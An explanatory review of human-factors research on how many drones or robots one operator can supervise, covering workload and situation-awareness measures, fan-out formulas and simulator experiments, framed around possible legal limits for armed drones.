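# How many drones one operator can supervise: workload evidence and the case for legal limits

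## What it means for one person to supervise several drones

Drones are aircraft with no pilot on board. A person on the ground controls them by radio, and for most of their history each drone had at least one dedicated operator. Software can now hold a drone steady, fly it along a route and steer it around some obstacles, so one person can look after two drones, or even ten. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried for more than twenty years to establish how many drones are too many for one person. The US Defense Department raised the question in its drone roadmap for 2005–2030, and Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found researchers still trying to answer it a decade later.

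The number of drones one person can supervise matters to armed forces and delivery companies that want to fly more drones with fewer staff. It also matters to anyone who wants a legal limit on how many armed drones one person may oversee, because such a limit needs a number or an agreed way of finding one.

### A short mission with four drones

Suppose an operator at a ground station has four drones circling near their launch point and a list of sites to inspect. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues gave a similar job to fifteen active-duty drone pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots were responsible for one, three and five simulated MQ-9 Reapers, which are large military drones, in separate 40-minute runs.

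The first steps are not hard. The operator assigns tasks to the four drones in turn, choosing a site for each one, setting the orbit it will fly there and sending the command. When Drone 1 arrives, the operator starts a stopwatch, because the drone has to circle for four or five minutes before it moves on. By then Drone 2 is arriving too.

Between commands, the operator monitors the drones. The main map at Ames displayed traffic warnings from the viewpoint of one drone at a time, with a small summary card for each of the others. If an airplane came too close to Drone 3 while the map showed Drone 1's warnings, the operator would hear a tone and have to find and click Drone 3's card, read the new display, and steer Drone 3 clear. Switching added two or three seconds to the Ames pilots' first response. But when two drones encountered traffic at once, the pilots took about 30 seconds on average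 to start maneuvering the one whose warnings were not on the map.

Then Drone 2 stops reporting. The Ames scripts contained no lost link, but links do fail in the field. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a swarm exercise in which vehicles dropped out whenever they lost line of sight to the radio base station. The icon for Drone 2 now shows only its last reported position, and the drone may be behind a hill or on the ground. Drones typically have a preset response to a lost link, such as flying home, so the operator has to remember what Drone 2 will do, keep the others out of its way and decide whether to give its site to another drone.

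Meanwhile, a message arrives about a possible downed aircraft, and only Drone 4 has a camera. The operator sends it over, searches the video, decides whether a pale shape in the scrub is a wing, takes a photograph and fills in a checklist. Monk and colleagues scheduled no traffic conflicts during their camera tasks, which made their version easier than working in real airspace.

When the operator returns to the other drones, Drone 1 has finished its inspection and is circling unnecessarily, and Drone 3 is still flying its detour. The Ames system made no sound when a conflict had passed, so the pilots had to remember to send a drone back to its route or notice that the warning had disappeared. On average, they left a drone circling 16 seconds longer than necessary when they supervised one, 76 seconds with three and 214 seconds with five. They still finished more tasks in total with five drones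 than with three, and they lost safe separation from other traffic in only three of 265 scripted conflicts. Whether five drones were too many depends on whether failure means losing safe separation or wasting the drones' time.

### Steering, supervising and commanding

People use "controlling several drones" for quite different jobs. Porat and colleagues distinguish them using a model by the engineer Mary Cummings and her co-workers, which divides the work into three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop covers navigation, including routes, timing and areas to avoid. The outermost loop covers decisions about the mission and how to use the camera or other payload. Checking the vehicle's health is part of all three loops.

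Someone who steers a single drone by hand works in the innermost control loop, where a lapse of a few seconds can matter, and has little attention left for anything else. Porat and colleagues saw this with ground robots that patrolled a border fence at 7 km/h. When one soldier drove and another watched the fence, they missed 2% of the hazards on it and took 3 seconds to spot one. A soldier doing both jobs missed 5% and took 9 seconds. Only three people were tested doing both jobs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but performance fell even with a single vehicle.

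In the four-drone mission, the operator supervises four independent drones. The drones fly themselves, while the operator sets goals, monitors them and steps in when needed. Researchers call this supervisory control. Each drone has its own task and its own problems, so adding a fifth drone gives the operator another task and more problems to handle.

A swarm is a group of vehicles that coordinate among themselves and take commands as a group. In the exercise that Adams and colleagues describe, the commander could point at a building and order surveillance of it without naming any vehicle. Software called the dispatcher then picked nearby drones with the right cameras. The drones planned their own paths and could swap places when batteries ran low. Much of the commander's work had also happened beforehand, in a mission plan with phases that the commander released one at a time. Under this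 arrangement, the burden depends more on the number of groups and surprises than on the number of vehicles.

The line between a swarm and a set of independent drones is less firm than it sounds. A swarm's commander could also select one vehicle and order it home. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that operators often still need access to individual robots, for instance to diagnose a fault. When something goes wrong, a person commanding a swarm may therefore have to supervise separate drones, and a safety limit would have to cover that situation.

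### Ratios, and the people they leave out

Operations are usually described by their ratio of people to drones. A 1:1 operation has one person and one drone, and a 1:N operation has one person and N drones, so the mission above was 1:4. The label m:N describes a team of m people who share N drones, but it is used loosely. NASA's *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* applies it to both a lone pilot and a small team.

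Three people who share twelve drones, unlike three separate operators with four each, can pass a drone to a colleague when it is landing or has a mechanical fault. *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)*, from Aptima, a contractor that studies the question for NASA, lists those moments as sources of excessive workload. Sharing also has drawbacks. Porat and colleagues had operators watch a building through three drones and report the vehicles that came and went. Teams of three missed 1% of the arrivals and departures, against 3% for a lone operator who had extra software tools. But the teams reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, against 8% for the lone operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the task, against three and a half.

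Air traffic control complicates the count further. Pilots and controllers still communicate mostly by voice, and Uncrewed Systems, a trade magazine, reports that one pilot has difficulty talking to several controllers at the same time. The NASA paper discusses but does not recommend letting operators switch from shared control to a dedicated pilot for a single aircraft. Someone would have to be available to take over, and a drone-to-operator ratio that describes normal flight would not count that person.

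The ratio of drones to operators doesn't count the other people the work requires. During the swarm exercise, one commander gave the orders, while a team laid out the vehicles, set up the dispatcher, watched for danger in the field and changed batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes. One person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that the scenario had knocked out, and an experimenter relayed messages that needed the commander's answer. Some of these jobs existed only because it was an exercise, but any real operation with such drones would still need battery changes and repairs. Military surveillance flights also depend on image analysts to watch the video and identify what it shows, and more drones produce more video. Simulators leave out most of this work. At Ames, the aircraft were already in the air when each run began, so nobody had to launch them.

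A ratio of 1:100 can therefore be accurate about who gives the orders and leave open how many people the operation needs.

### Measuring workload

Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, treats workload as the burden on the operator of doing what the mission requires. It depends on the task's demands relative to the operator's capacity, so supervising the same four drones may be a heavy workload for a tired novice and a very light one for a rested expert.

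The standard way to measure it is to ask. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on 16 experiments, some of them on supervisory control, to build a questionnaire with six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's view of their own performance. The person also goes through all fifteen possible pairs of these and picks, from each pair, the one closer to their own idea of workload. The number of picks becomes that item's weight:

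$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Here each rating *r* runs from 0 to 100 and the weights *w* add up to 15. If an operator picks mental demand in all five of its pairs and rates it 90, that item adds 30 points to the score. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average. Hart found 29 comparisons of the two methods, with mixed results.

Operators usually fill in the questionnaire after the task, so two very hard minutes can go unnoticed in a moderate score for the whole run. Recent experience also affects the ratings. Hunt and colleagues tested this by showing people seven-second clips of a simulated flock from which one drone vanished. After a cut of two drones, viewers tended to rate the work at least as hard as viewers did when the flock had stayed at that smaller size. The effect was modest and faded with bigger cuts, and the 34 participants across two studies only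 watched the drones. Still, taking drones away from a struggling operator may not bring immediate relief.

Ratings can also differ from performance. A person may perform well but find the work exhausting, or find a dull watch-keeping task surprisingly tiring. The main problem for a legal limit is the lack of a "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were a long way from one that would hold across different tasks.

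Body sensors can estimate workload without waiting for the operator to fill in a questionnaire. Adams and colleagues fitted their commanders with a chest strap that recorded heartbeat, breathing and posture, and added a microphone and a noise meter. Software turned the readings into a workload estimate every five seconds, and an experimenter also asked for spoken ratings about every ten minutes. However, stress and physical effort also affect heartbeat, and combining several signals only partly solves this problem. Equipment can also fail in the field. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, so the researchers filled the gaps with substitute values.

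An eye tracker records where a person looks, for how long, and how wide the pupils are. These measurements are an imperfect guide to workload, even in a job that consists largely of looking, because a person can stare at a warning without taking it in, and pupils react to light as well as to effort. The swarm commanders wore virtual-reality headsets that left no room for a tracker, so Adams and colleagues took the visual part of the workload estimate from a standard model rather than from direct measurements of the commanders' eyes.

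The simplest measure of workload is utilization, the share of time an operator is busy with required tasks. An operator who is busy for seven minutes out of ten has a utilization of 70%. The result depends on what the researcher counts as busy. Clicks and commands are easy to log, but time spent worrying about a drone that has gone silent doesn't appear in the log. Utilization also counts a minute spent on a routine orbit the same as a minute spent deciding whether a person in the video is holding a weapon.

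### Measuring situation awareness

An operator can be comfortable and still have lost track of what is going on. Keeping track is called situation awareness. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* gives the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which covers perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In the four-drone mission, the operator perceives that Drone 2 has gone quiet, understands that it has passed behind a hill and expects it back in half a minute.

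The classic test of situation awareness freezes a simulation without warning and asks the operator questions, such as which drone has the least battery left. Endsley, in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, reported two studies in which such pauses were not intrusive. Nobody can freeze a real drone in flight, so Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tried brain recordings as a substitute.

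Another approach is to ask operators questions while the task runs. Monk and colleagues did this through chat messages, some of which asked pilots how many missions they had completed so far. This works outside a simulator, but each question gives the operator another task. A late answer may come from someone who knew the answer but was busy. A question can also remind an operator of a drone they had forgotten, which changes what it was meant to measure.

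Workload and situation awareness are not interchangeable measures. Hart found studies in which the two rose together, studies in which one rose as the other fell, and studies in which they were unrelated. An operator who was relaxed because they had missed a problem could therefore still meet a rule that capped only workload.

### From fewer than two vehicles to more than a hundred

Published estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle range from fewer than two to more than a hundred. Adams and colleagues pose the question about a hundred robots in their paper's title and answer "Yes!" Another team in the same US military research program asked in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) whether one operator could command 150 or more. Researchers also use a formula to estimate the number, which they call "fan-out", from how long a vehicle can go unattended and how long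 it then occupies the operator.

Better software and different standards of success explain some of the spread, but much of it depends on what the operator has to do. In one line of research by Porat and colleagues, experienced military operators who only checked the health of their drones, with an icon to flag each fault, managed 15 to 17 at once. Those who had to run the mission and work the cameras could handle no more than three. Given four video feeds, some operators said they felt lost and stopped looking at the fourth drone.

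## How the number of vehicles is calculated

The usual formula for fan-out comes from research on ground robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich wanted to measure how far a robot stretches one person's attention. They started with a robot that nobody is attending to. For example, a robot might drive in the direction its operator chose until it meets a tree, then stop. The longer the operator looks away, the more likely it is that the robot has stopped, so its expected performance falls with time.

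Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can be left unattended before its performance falls to the lowest acceptable level, which someone has to choose. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then takes to find out what has gone wrong, think of a solution and send a command.

In one full cycle of NT + IT seconds, the robot occupies its operator for IT seconds. Olsen and Goodrich called this share the robot's attention demand:

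$$\text{attention demand} = \frac{IT}{NT + IT}$$

A robot that takes up a sixth of a person's attention leaves room for five more like it. Fan-out (FO) is therefore the inverse of the attention demand:

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose each drone flies acceptably for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. After attending to Drone 1, the operator has time to attend to five more drones before Drone 1 needs attention again. The formula gives the same answer, since 120 divided by 20 is six. With a seventh drone, a full round would take 140 seconds, and every drone would spend 20 seconds of each round below the acceptable level.

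Engineers can raise the fan-out by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time. Doubling the neglect time to 200 seconds gives a fan-out of 11, and so does halving the interaction time to 10 seconds. But the two times affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long while, but writing the orders could take the operator as much time as the robot's independence had saved.

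They also pointed out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next tree. This raises fan-out even though the job takes longer. If a regulator used fan-out to set a limit, a manufacturer could get a higher fan-out by slowing its drone down or by using a looser definition of acceptable performance.

### Measuring the two times

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, without testing whole fleets. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished with a robot, the software locked it for between 5 and 60 seconds and gave the student a second robot or arithmetic problems. The researchers could then chart how a robot's performance fell while it was neglected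 and how quickly the student restored it.

How well a robot worked without attention depended heavily on the type of control. After 30 seconds, a robot that followed a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity. Robots that needed a joystick or a new instruction at each junction had dropped to zero or close to it.

The researchers then repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight students played Tetris between interactions. The waypoint robot again tolerated neglect better than the one that took instructions at junctions, but it no longer performed better overall, because its position estimate was imprecise and some waypoints were misplaced. A neglect time measured in a simulator may therefore be wrong for the same software in the field.

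In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time with no operator present. They put a simulated robot in a random spot, gave it a random goal and timed it until it got stuck. Videotapes showed that the resulting times were consistently too long because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end. People also often gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them with longer ones.

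Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is

$$FO = \frac{AT}{IT}$$

The two versions give the same number if the vehicle keeps working while its operator attends to it. If the vehicle is idle during that time, they differ by one. In the example, activity time would then be 100 seconds and fan-out would be five, because five drones do useful work while the operator attends to the sixth.

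Interaction time is harder to measure because the operator spends most of it thinking. Olsen and Wood divided it into four parts: choosing which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. The first two probably take longer as the fleet grows, so an interaction time measured with two vehicles may underestimate the time needed with ten.

One experiment measured fan-out directly, as the average number of a person's robots that were moving. In each race, eight people competed to find ten targets in a maze, using 18 simulated robots each. The races offered cash prizes because some earlier participants, who received a flat payment, had not really tried. Fan-out was much higher with prizes, and an operator in the sixth hour of a quiet shift can't be expected to make the same effort.

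| What the robot did at an obstacle | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounced off and tried again | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planned a way around it | 5.11 | 9.09 |

All three robots had the same controls, so if the formula is right, dividing activity time by fan-out should give roughly the same interaction effort for each. In these two sets of races, the differences were not statistically significant. The fit was worse on a smaller screen, where people had to scroll and the simplest robot needed noticeably more effort than the other two. At the highest speed Olsen and Wood tried with the simplest robot, its fan-out was 0.89, which means people could not keep even one robot going all the time. The version of the formula that uses neglect time can never give a number below one.

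This method also doesn't penalize unused robots. Olsen and Wood gave operators more robots than anyone could manage and counted the ones in motion. That seems fine for a maze search, where a spare robot sits idle, but not for armed drones, because a count of active vehicles would hide a drone that its operator had stopped monitoring.

### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

In the example with six drones, the operator notices every problem immediately and no two drones need help at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that real operators do not work this smoothly and that researchers should count the resulting delays, of which they described three kinds.

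A vehicle waits while the operator works on its problem, and part of that time is reorientation, in which the operator remembers what the vehicle was doing and why. It also waits in a queue when the operator is busy with another vehicle, and it waits when the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realize that anything is wrong.

Their revised formula is

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

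where the wait time (WT) is the sum of the queue waits and the waits from lost situation awareness. Reorientation does not appear as a separate term, because it is already part of the interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to know how large it was, but their software only recorded cursor movements and clicks, which did not reveal when an operator had stopped remembering and started solving.

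If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds per cycle, the formula gives 100 / (20 + 30) + 1, or three drones instead of six.

Waiting also reduces the benefit of better controls. Suppose a new interface shortens the interaction time from 20 seconds to 5. Without waits, fan-out rises from 6 to 21. If each drone waits 30 seconds because the operator is slow to notice that it needs a command, fan-out rises only from 3 to just under 4.

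Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea on twelve people, most of them student officers or serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. The drones flew themselves. The operator changed plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, an easier one with 7 events that required a new plan and a harder one with 13.

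Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of wait time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. On average, these waits came to 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 seconds for queues. Typically, an operator forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away.

Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity for the harder session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator plan. The drop was smallest with management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Predicted capacity still fell in that case because people failed to notice problems that the computer left to them.

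These percentages come from a small experiment. Only three people used each version of the software, and none had operated real drones. The researchers inferred that an operator had lost situation awareness whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing visible, so they may have counted someone who was thinking about the problem as unaware of it.

The formula itself is also debatable. When an operator overlooks a problem, it makes sense to add the lost time to the interaction time. But while a drone waits in a queue, the operator is working on another drone, and the formula already counts that work. Adding the queueing time as well is better understood as a penalty for letting vehicles deteriorate. The formula is somewhat circular too, because it uses waiting times to calculate fleet size, and waiting times depend on fleet size. Cummings and Mitchell measured waits with four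 drones, and eight would probably have waited longer. They presented the result as a more conservative upper limit and did not claim that it predicts exactly how many vehicles a person can control.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Even with waits included, the calculation assumes identical vehicles with separate jobs. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, objected that the original metric depends on ideal conditions and proposed a different definition for soccer-playing humanoid robots. Few drone missions meet those ideal conditions either.

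Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Their experiment shows that predictions based on individual robots can be too pessimistic when the robots can do one another's jobs. They used measurements from individual robots to predict how quickly 24 people, each with three robots, would collect nine targets. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes, people with the less capable robots finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any target, so the operators parked the robots in different areas and used whichever was closest to the next target.

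Cooperation can also add work. Two drones might have to hold positions on either side of a building so that their cameras cover every exit. After attending to one, the operator may have to spend part of its neglect time adjusting the other. An extended version of the neglect-tolerance model therefore splits neglect time into occupied time, which the operator must spend on the vehicle's partners, and free time. If 40 of the 100 seconds in the example are occupied, the remaining 60 are enough for three unrelated drones instead of five.

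*Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* connects fan-out with tasks in which the operator's work grows in proportion to the number of robots. The work grows faster when the operator has to carefully coordinate the robots. For example, an operator who had to keep every pair of drones from colliding would have 15 pairs to watch with six drones and 66 with twelve.

**Vehicles of different types.** A single fan-out number means little for a mixed fleet, so Crandall and colleagues use a test instead. Each vehicle must be able to last while the operator attends to all the others:

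$$NT_i \geq \sum_{j \neq i} IT_j \quad \text{for every vehicle } i$$

An operator might supervise three survey drones that can each be left alone for 100 seconds and one drone that follows a moving car and can be left alone for only 30. Every interaction takes 20 seconds. The average neglect time is 82.5 seconds, which gives a fan-out of about five and suggests that four drones are safe. But the three survey drones keep the operator busy for 60 seconds, so the fleet fails the test because the drone following the car is left alone for 30 seconds too long.

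Fan-out is calculated from averages, but a fleet with a low average workload can still overwhelm its operator when several vehicles need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates from trials with one robot at a time that a person who stepped in to help ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. By the same arithmetic, one person could look after 32 robots on the most demanding task and 117 on the easiest. The paper warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot could wait for help.

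Drones are likely to send alerts simultaneously because a gust front or a jammed radio link affects all of them at once. If six drones in the earlier example needed help at the same moment, the last would wait 100 seconds and the average wait would be 50 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell saw a similar pattern in one group of operators during the harder session. Most of that group's queueing time came from a few large queues late in the mission, when several difficult changes of plan arrived together.

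The formula assumes that the operator interacts with each vehicle separately. That assumption fails when one command moves a swarm of twenty drones, and it may then be better to count groups instead of vehicles. An operator with a fan-out of six would command six groups of twenty, or 120 drones, which is one way to reach the very large numbers in the swarm literature.

The calculation holds only while each group behaves as a single vehicle. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extended the fan-out model to group commands and found that operators need these commands to manage large teams, but lose some ability to observe and direct individual members when using them. A faulty drone that needs individual attention adds its own interaction time, and the operator has less information about it than they would in a fleet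 of six.

### What the operator believes about the vehicle

Olsen and Wood had noticed that people step in early when they don't trust a robot. Two decades later, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, including Goodrich, built this observation into the formula in *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025). They argue that neglect time mixes up how long the robot can manage by itself with how long the operator thinks it can.

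This model replaces neglect time with the robot's ability and the operator's belief about that ability. The robot's ability sets the potential fan-out, which is an upper bound. The actual fan-out also depends on the operator's belief, and it falls further below the bound as the gap between belief and ability grows.

The earlier numbers give a rough example of how operators lose some of the benefit of a drone's autonomy by returning to it too early or too late. The drone can fly alone for 100 seconds, so the potential fan-out is six. A nervous operator who returns to each drone after 40 seconds has time for only three. An overconfident operator who stays away for 160 seconds has time for more drones, but each one spends 60 seconds of every cycle waiting for help.

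If operators check on drones too often, doubling the time a drone can fly alone will do little to raise the number each operator can supervise until operators believe the drone can fly that long. Training, or a display that shows how long each drone can safely continue, might raise the number more than better autopilot software. This is an inference from the model, but Perkins similarly concludes that how far a team can grow depends on the match between the robot's ability and the operator's attention, not on autonomy alone.

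Perkins and colleagues tested the model against the two most common fan-out models in a study with human operators. Both older models overestimated fan-out, and the new one came closer to what people achieved. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports a second test in a new setting, with uncertainty about the environment, the robots' behavior and their interactions with the operator. The new model was again more accurate. It also has an upper bound, which the older models lack, and it stayed within that bound after the researchers corrected for measurement error.

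Perkins's dissertation covers three successive experiments and describes the improvement in accuracy as significant. These results all come from one research group, and other teams have yet to show that the model works as well for drones in the air. But earlier studies found errors in the same direction. Olsen and Wood found that neglect times measured without a user were too long, and Cummings and Mitchell found that leaving out waits overstated capacity. An estimate based mainly on what the vehicle can do will probably be too high.

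### Why fan-out is a ceiling

An operator at the calculated fan-out has no time for a radio call, a second look at a doubtful image or a drink of water. In the example, six drones at 20 seconds each take up the entire 120-second round.

If an operator supervising six drones is interrupted for 60 seconds, each drone waits an extra 60 seconds for its next turn, a total of 360 seconds. With four drones, the operator has 40 free seconds in every round. If the interruption begins when that free time does, each drone waits only an extra 20 seconds, a total of 80.

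Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, a 70% cap allows 4.2 drones, so four in practice. Five would keep the operator busy 83% of the time. These figures leave out waiting time, and the 70% threshold comes from particular tasks, so it would be rash to assume that one operator could safely supervise four real drones with these times.

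Some evidence suggests that spare capacity also improves results. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) studied teams of operators who shared a set of independent robots. An experiment with people suggested that operators who coordinate may have unused capacity. Simulations then provided some evidence that people may be more effective when they work below their maximum. This evidence is not strong, because the operators were simulated, and it does not establish how much spare capacity a team should keep. It does count against assuming that an operator with free time should be given another drone.

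Olsen and Goodrich warned that memory, as well as free time, limits fan-out, because the operator must keep track of what each robot is doing and what it can do. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in *FleetScape*, in which six experienced pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones that inspected buildings. The drones appeared as miniatures on a three-dimensional map inside a headset. The pilots could supervise five to ten drones and still follow the situation. With larger fleets, they increasingly waited for alerts and dealt with whatever came up, roughly as people do when they have enough time for the drones but have lost track of them.

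## Simulator experiments that added vehicles until performance fell

Fan-out is a prediction, but simulator experiments can show more directly what happens to operators' work as they are given more vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell noted that operators in such simulations had controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, with varying amounts of automation. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared these studies in a meta-analysis, along with studies of ground vehicles.

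In most of the experiments, the same people do the same job with a smaller and a larger number of vehicles. If they score lower with the larger number, then it is harder to handle, but the smaller number may still be unsafe.

### One drone against two

Adding a second drone hurt performance in an experiment at the University of Illinois. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) describes 36 student pilots, all with at least a private license. The number in the abstract is 24, but the statistics fit 36. The same researchers published what appears to be the same experiment in a journal in 2005.

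Each pilot flew one ten-leg reconnaissance mission with a single simulated drone and another with two. Each drone had its own monitor, joystick and keypad. On every leg, the pilot took the drone to a building and answered a question about it, such as how many tanks stood nearby. Along the way, the pilot searched the camera picture for a camouflaged bunker and watched four gauges for signs of a failure. One group steered by joystick and read everything on the screen. A second group also steered by joystick but heard their instructions and alarms. A third typed coordinates and let an autopilot steer.

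Adding the second drone did no measurable harm to the main task. The pilots stayed on course just as well and described the buildings about as quickly and accurately. But they found fewer bunkers: detection fell from 57% to 40% in the joystick group, from 45% to 28% in the group with sound and from 92% to 79% in the autopilot group. Pilots who had to watch their gauges without an alarm took three to four seconds longer to notice a failure. The pilots also asked for their instructions again more often.

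Some of the missed bunkers never appeared on camera because the pilot had strayed off course, but that explains only part of the loss. Of the bunkers that did appear, the joystick group spotted 76% with one drone and 52% with two.

Wickens and colleagues asked whether one operator could control two drones, and answered with a "very qualified" yes. They noted that the automation in their simulator was essentially perfect. How much the loss in performance matters depends on the mission. One pilot could manage both drones if the job is to inspect ten known buildings. But the joystick group missed 43% of the bunkers even with one drone, which matters if the mission includes finding them.

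*Situation Awareness in Multiple UAV Control* (Durga, 2011), a master's thesis at San José State University, made the same comparison with people who only monitored their drones. They still made more errors with two drones than with one, and the measures of workload and situation awareness were also worse. Participants used one of three management styles with different levels of automation, and the style made no significant difference.

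In the harshest test, McGuire and Monarrez (2021), in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, gave operators of the ScanEagle, a small military drone, four simulated aircraft at once and had them handle emergencies. In one scenario, the engines failed and the operator had to keep the aircraft clear of each other and decide which to recover first. In another, two aircraft lost their engines while two climbed out of control.

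Five of the six operators violated airspace when they managed more than one aircraft, and there were also collisions and misdiagnosed faults. McGuire and Monarrez concluded that ScanEagle operators were "not yet prepared" to control several aircraft each. Their poster gives no error rate for one aircraft in the same kind of trouble, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the number of aircraft. Four emergencies at once are also rare unless they have a common cause, so the result is better evidence about how operators perform in severe emergencies than in ordinary flights.

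### Between three and seven drones

Operators seem to handle more drones before their performance falls when the drones fly themselves. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, had 24 Air Force Academy cadets supervise three drones for eight minutes and five drones for another eight. The computer proposed new routes, which the cadets accepted or rejected. The cadets also marked enemy tanks in images from the drones, identified unknown aircraft, responded to a warning light and counted symbols on the map.

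The cadets correctly identified 92% of the enemy tanks with either three or five drones, but did worse on most other measures with five. They took nearly 12 seconds to respond to an unknown aircraft, up from 8.5 with three drones, and 7.7 seconds to decide on a new route, up from 6.1. They completed 71% of the warning-light tasks, which they had to start within ten seconds, down from 91%.

The cadets' responses to unknown aircraft, their top priority, slowed by 40%, but their accuracy at marking tanks, which ranked third, did not fall. One possible reason is that the images waited in a queue, so a cadet who got to one late could still mark it correctly, and the accuracy score would not show the delay.

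An earlier experiment in the same simulator compared two drones with four and found no significant differences, except in combination with other variables. Performance on this task may therefore start to fall at around five drones, or it may start to fall earlier, but by too little for that experiment to detect.

A video search task also produced mixed results. In *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009), 24 employees at an Air Force base looked for military targets in one-minute clips from very small drones. They found about 75% of the targets whether they watched one, two or four videos at once, but average false alarms rose from 1.37 with one video to 2.16 with two and 4.83 with four.

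Four videos also contain four times as many things to mistake for a target. The false alarms per video were 1.37, 1.08 and 1.21, so people may not have become more careless with each video. For armed drones, the total would matter more, because each false alarm is a possible attack on the wrong target. The steady hit rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each person saw only about four targets in each condition, and Carretta and colleagues suspected that the clips were too short and too empty to reveal a decline.

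Two people sharing the work had even less trouble. In a 2010 Dutch experiment, eight pairs of students flew missions with one to four simulated aircraft. One student in each pair supervised the routes and instruments while the other ran the cameras. The supervising student's workload ratings rose with the number of aircraft, but neither situation awareness ratings nor performance changed significantly. Every pair found all its targets, reported every system failure correctly and kept its aircraft out of missile range.

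Perfect scores in every condition mean the task was too easy to show where a limit lies. Once a student reported a failure and acknowledged it, the simulator repaired the aircraft, so the students didn't have to do the work that overwhelmed the ScanEagle operators. Even with four aircraft, two people shared the task, so there were only two aircraft per person.

The most recent of these experiments measured how well pilots knew where their drones were. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025), five military helicopter pilots sat in a cockpit simulator but did not have to fly. They used touch screens to send automated drones to places and targets on a map. Occasional messages told them to look at a particular drone, and an eye tracker recorded how long they took to find it.

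| Drones | Readings | Median time to find the drone | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.71 s |

Shillig and colleagues had expected pilots to track five to seven objects, but concluded that the real capacity was much lower because the median time rose when they added a third drone. However, none of the differences was statistically significant, and times with four drones were nearly as good as with two. The researchers also added drones gradually during the session, so the pilots had more practice by the time they had seven. The experiment is useful mainly for its record of how people lose track of a drone.

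### Sixteen missiles and the 70% figure

The experiment with the most vehicles in this group used missiles. The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk can change its target in flight, so someone has to watch the missiles and redirect them. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes a simulator for that job, which 42 Navy personnel tried. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for each missile's remaining fuel and time of impact. The other had a chat window and a table of which missiles could still reach which targets.

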